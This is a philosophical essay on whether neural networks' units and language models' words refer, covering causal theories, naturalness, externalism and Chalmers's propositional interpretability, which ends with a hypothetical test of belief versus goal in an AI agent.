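If a name refers to whatever has the right causal link with its use, then "Flopsy" refers to Flopsy, and most proxies are ruled out. Light from Flopsy reaches the people who use her name, whereas nothing reaches them from a set, and a carrot in another field has no special connection with the word.

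Putnam replied that the causal theory is just more theory. "Causes" is also a word, and an interpreter can reassign it so that "The name refers to whatever causes people to use it" comes out true with Rex as the referent. Lewis answered in 1984 that this changes the requirement. A causal theory requires the correct interpretation to match the actual causes, not merely to make the sentence stating the theory true.

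Lewis seems right, but we still need a reason to believe the causal theory, and the theory does little to settle whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits, their stages or their parts. As Williams points out, speech that is causally related to rabbits is typically also related to their stages and parts, since any light that comes off a rabbit comes off some part of it at some moment. A researcher can trace how a pixel affects a unit in a network more precisely than any neuroscientist can trace such effects in a brain. But the causal links that favour Flopsy over the carrot run from the animal to the camera, so she can't find them in the weights.

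Lewis proposed that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things. If two interpretations fit the evidence equally well, the better one uses the more natural properties. Being a rabbit, for example, is more natural than being the universe minus a rabbit. Researchers already rely on a similar preference when they label a unit "dogs" without considering "dogs photographed before 2027 and cats photographed afterwards", even though every photograph that has ever activated the unit fits both labels.

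Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, argues that the proposal is well motivated but has severe limitations. It is weak against the original rivals, because a mass of undetached rabbit parts stands out from the grass as sharply as the rabbit does. Another worry is that if the most natural properties are physical ones, a definition of "rabbit" in terms of them would be enormously long. Whole numbers, by contrast, have short definitions, and Quine cites a theorem that allows a suitably formulated theory of the world to be reinterpreted as being only about them. A further problem for networks is that a natural property need not be a familiar one. An image classifier might track a texture that many things share but nobody has named.

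The remaining freedom to choose between interpretations doesn't affect any prediction. Interpreting the network in terms of dogs or of dog stages leads to the same predictions about which animal will get a dose and what will happen if someone edits the network. This didn't trouble Quine, who thought that reference is relative to a manual of translation, and that a speaker who takes her own language at face value can say that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, "whatever they are". A researcher who labels a unit "rabbit" is choosing a translation in the same way. The argument applies equally to people and machines, so it is no reason to say that people refer and networks don't.

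### Reference inherited from a community

Suppose two towns each have a bridge that the residents call the Old Bridge, and by coincidence the towns have produced identical texts about their bridges. A model trained on one town's texts could then have the same weights as a model trained on the other's. If both models write "The Old Bridge has five arches", externalists about reference would say that the two sentences are about different bridges because the words have different histories, but nobody could discover this difference by inspecting the models.

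Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen used externalism in 2024 to argue that a language model's words can refer. As Baggio and Murphy summarise it in *On the referential capacity of language models*, the argument starts from how people use names. Someone who has only ever seen the name "Peano" can use it to refer to the mathematician, because a chain of earlier uses leads back to him. If a friend called Luke writes in a message that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, he says something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. If ants happened to trace the same letters in the sand, the letters would mean nothing. A model learns from words that have the same kind of history as Luke's, so Mandelkern and Linzen cautiously conclude that its words refer too.

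Baggio and Murphy accept a version of this for names and for words such as "water" that stand for natural kinds. It matters, they explain, because if "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano refers to nobody, the mistakes in the biography are only mistakes in readers' interpretations of it. But they object that the argument covers few words. The chain for "democracy" does not start with an object. "Here" depends on where the speaker is, and "us" on whom the speaker has in mind, and they hold that a language model has neither a suitable location nor intentions. More fundamentally, they argue that facts about a speaker's mind determine how her words refer, and that, strictly speaking, people refer rather than words. They conclude that neither language models nor their words refer.

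That denial is hard to combine with their concern about false biographies. They suggest treating the characters that a model plays, rather than the model itself, as members of the linguistic community, so that readers can take "electron" in an AI-written summary to refer to electrons. This keeps the benefit of inherited reference but attributes it to the characters instead of the model. Some of their other objections are weaker. They point out that one model's tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and that such fragments need not have histories of their own. But written names refer even though their individual letters don't. They also imagine a fluent model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English, and think it obvious that nothing about reference would follow. An externalist can agree, since the words in those photographs have no history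 of use.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend externalism about AI more generally in *Making AI Intelligible*. Their main example is a program that scores loan applicants. They ask what makes its output mean that someone is a bad risk, and they look for the answer in the program's history and surroundings more than in its code. But existing externalist theories were built around human beings. Saul Kripke, for example, required someone who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. Cappelen and Dever propose to make such theories more abstract, so that they don't depend on features only people have.

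*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes a related account by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that concerns internal states as well as words. It is a version of teleosemantics in which a state's function is to carry information about something in the world, and the model needs no direct contact with that thing.

Rhee objects that these accounts still treat reference as a link between one word and one thing, and proposes "referential profiles" instead. A profile is the structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings, social uses and corrections through which an expression comes to refer to a thing or topic. A person's profile for Paris might include a street she remembers, while a model's has to come from text, where people's dealings with the city have left patterns that training encodes in the model's weights. Rhee cites interpretability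 findings, such as features for particular entities, as indirect evidence that models have profiles of this kind. The resulting reference would be derivative, and Rhee denies that it is the same kind humans have.

Profiles help explain how a model gets from the word "Paris" to the city in France in one conversation and the one in Texas in another, which a chain of uses doesn't explain. They don't fix a referent on their own, because much of a model's profile is a pattern of relations between words and internal states, and a proxy function preserves such patterns. Rhee presents the account as an extension of externalism, and it still needs the history that leads back to the city.

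Inherited reference, with or without a profile, would not give a model object-level representation. A program that copies sentences from an encyclopaedia prints words with the same histories as a language model's. Its "Peano" may well refer to Peano, yet nothing in the program represents that two mentions of the name are about the same man. Conversely, a camera system could track one of two identical suitcases that nobody has ever named. The kennel network can't use the history of the word "spaniel" to identify which of the lookalikes has had its dose. And if a model makes up a story about two women called Ann, no chain of uses leads back to either of them, so only the model's own way of binding facts to individuals can keep them apart. Researchers can study that binding by examining the network's internal workings.

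### From active concepts to propositions and attitudes

Even if everyone agreed on what each unit refers to, a list of active units would not show what the network represents about those things, because it leaves out how the concepts are combined. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. The system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* therefore distinguishes conceptual interpretability, the search for concepts, from propositional interpretability, the search for whole propositions and the system's attitudes to them.

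Knowing which proposition a system represents doesn't settle its attitude toward that proposition either. A system that represents members of some group as often being refused loans might believe that this happens, have it as a goal, or only be supposing it to see what would follow. Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of the most relevant attitudes in an AI system. Some of these would be active at a given moment and so show up in the activations. Others would be stored in the weights, as a person still believes that Paris is the capital of France while asleep.

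Chalmers allows for attitudes in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70. A researcher might test for the same difference between belief and goal in an AI agent. Suppose she finds a pattern in the agent that seems to stand for the proposition that the backup server is off, and she activates the pattern while the server is running. If it works as a belief, the agent should start making plans that don't rely on the backup. If it works as a goal, the agent should try to switch the server off.
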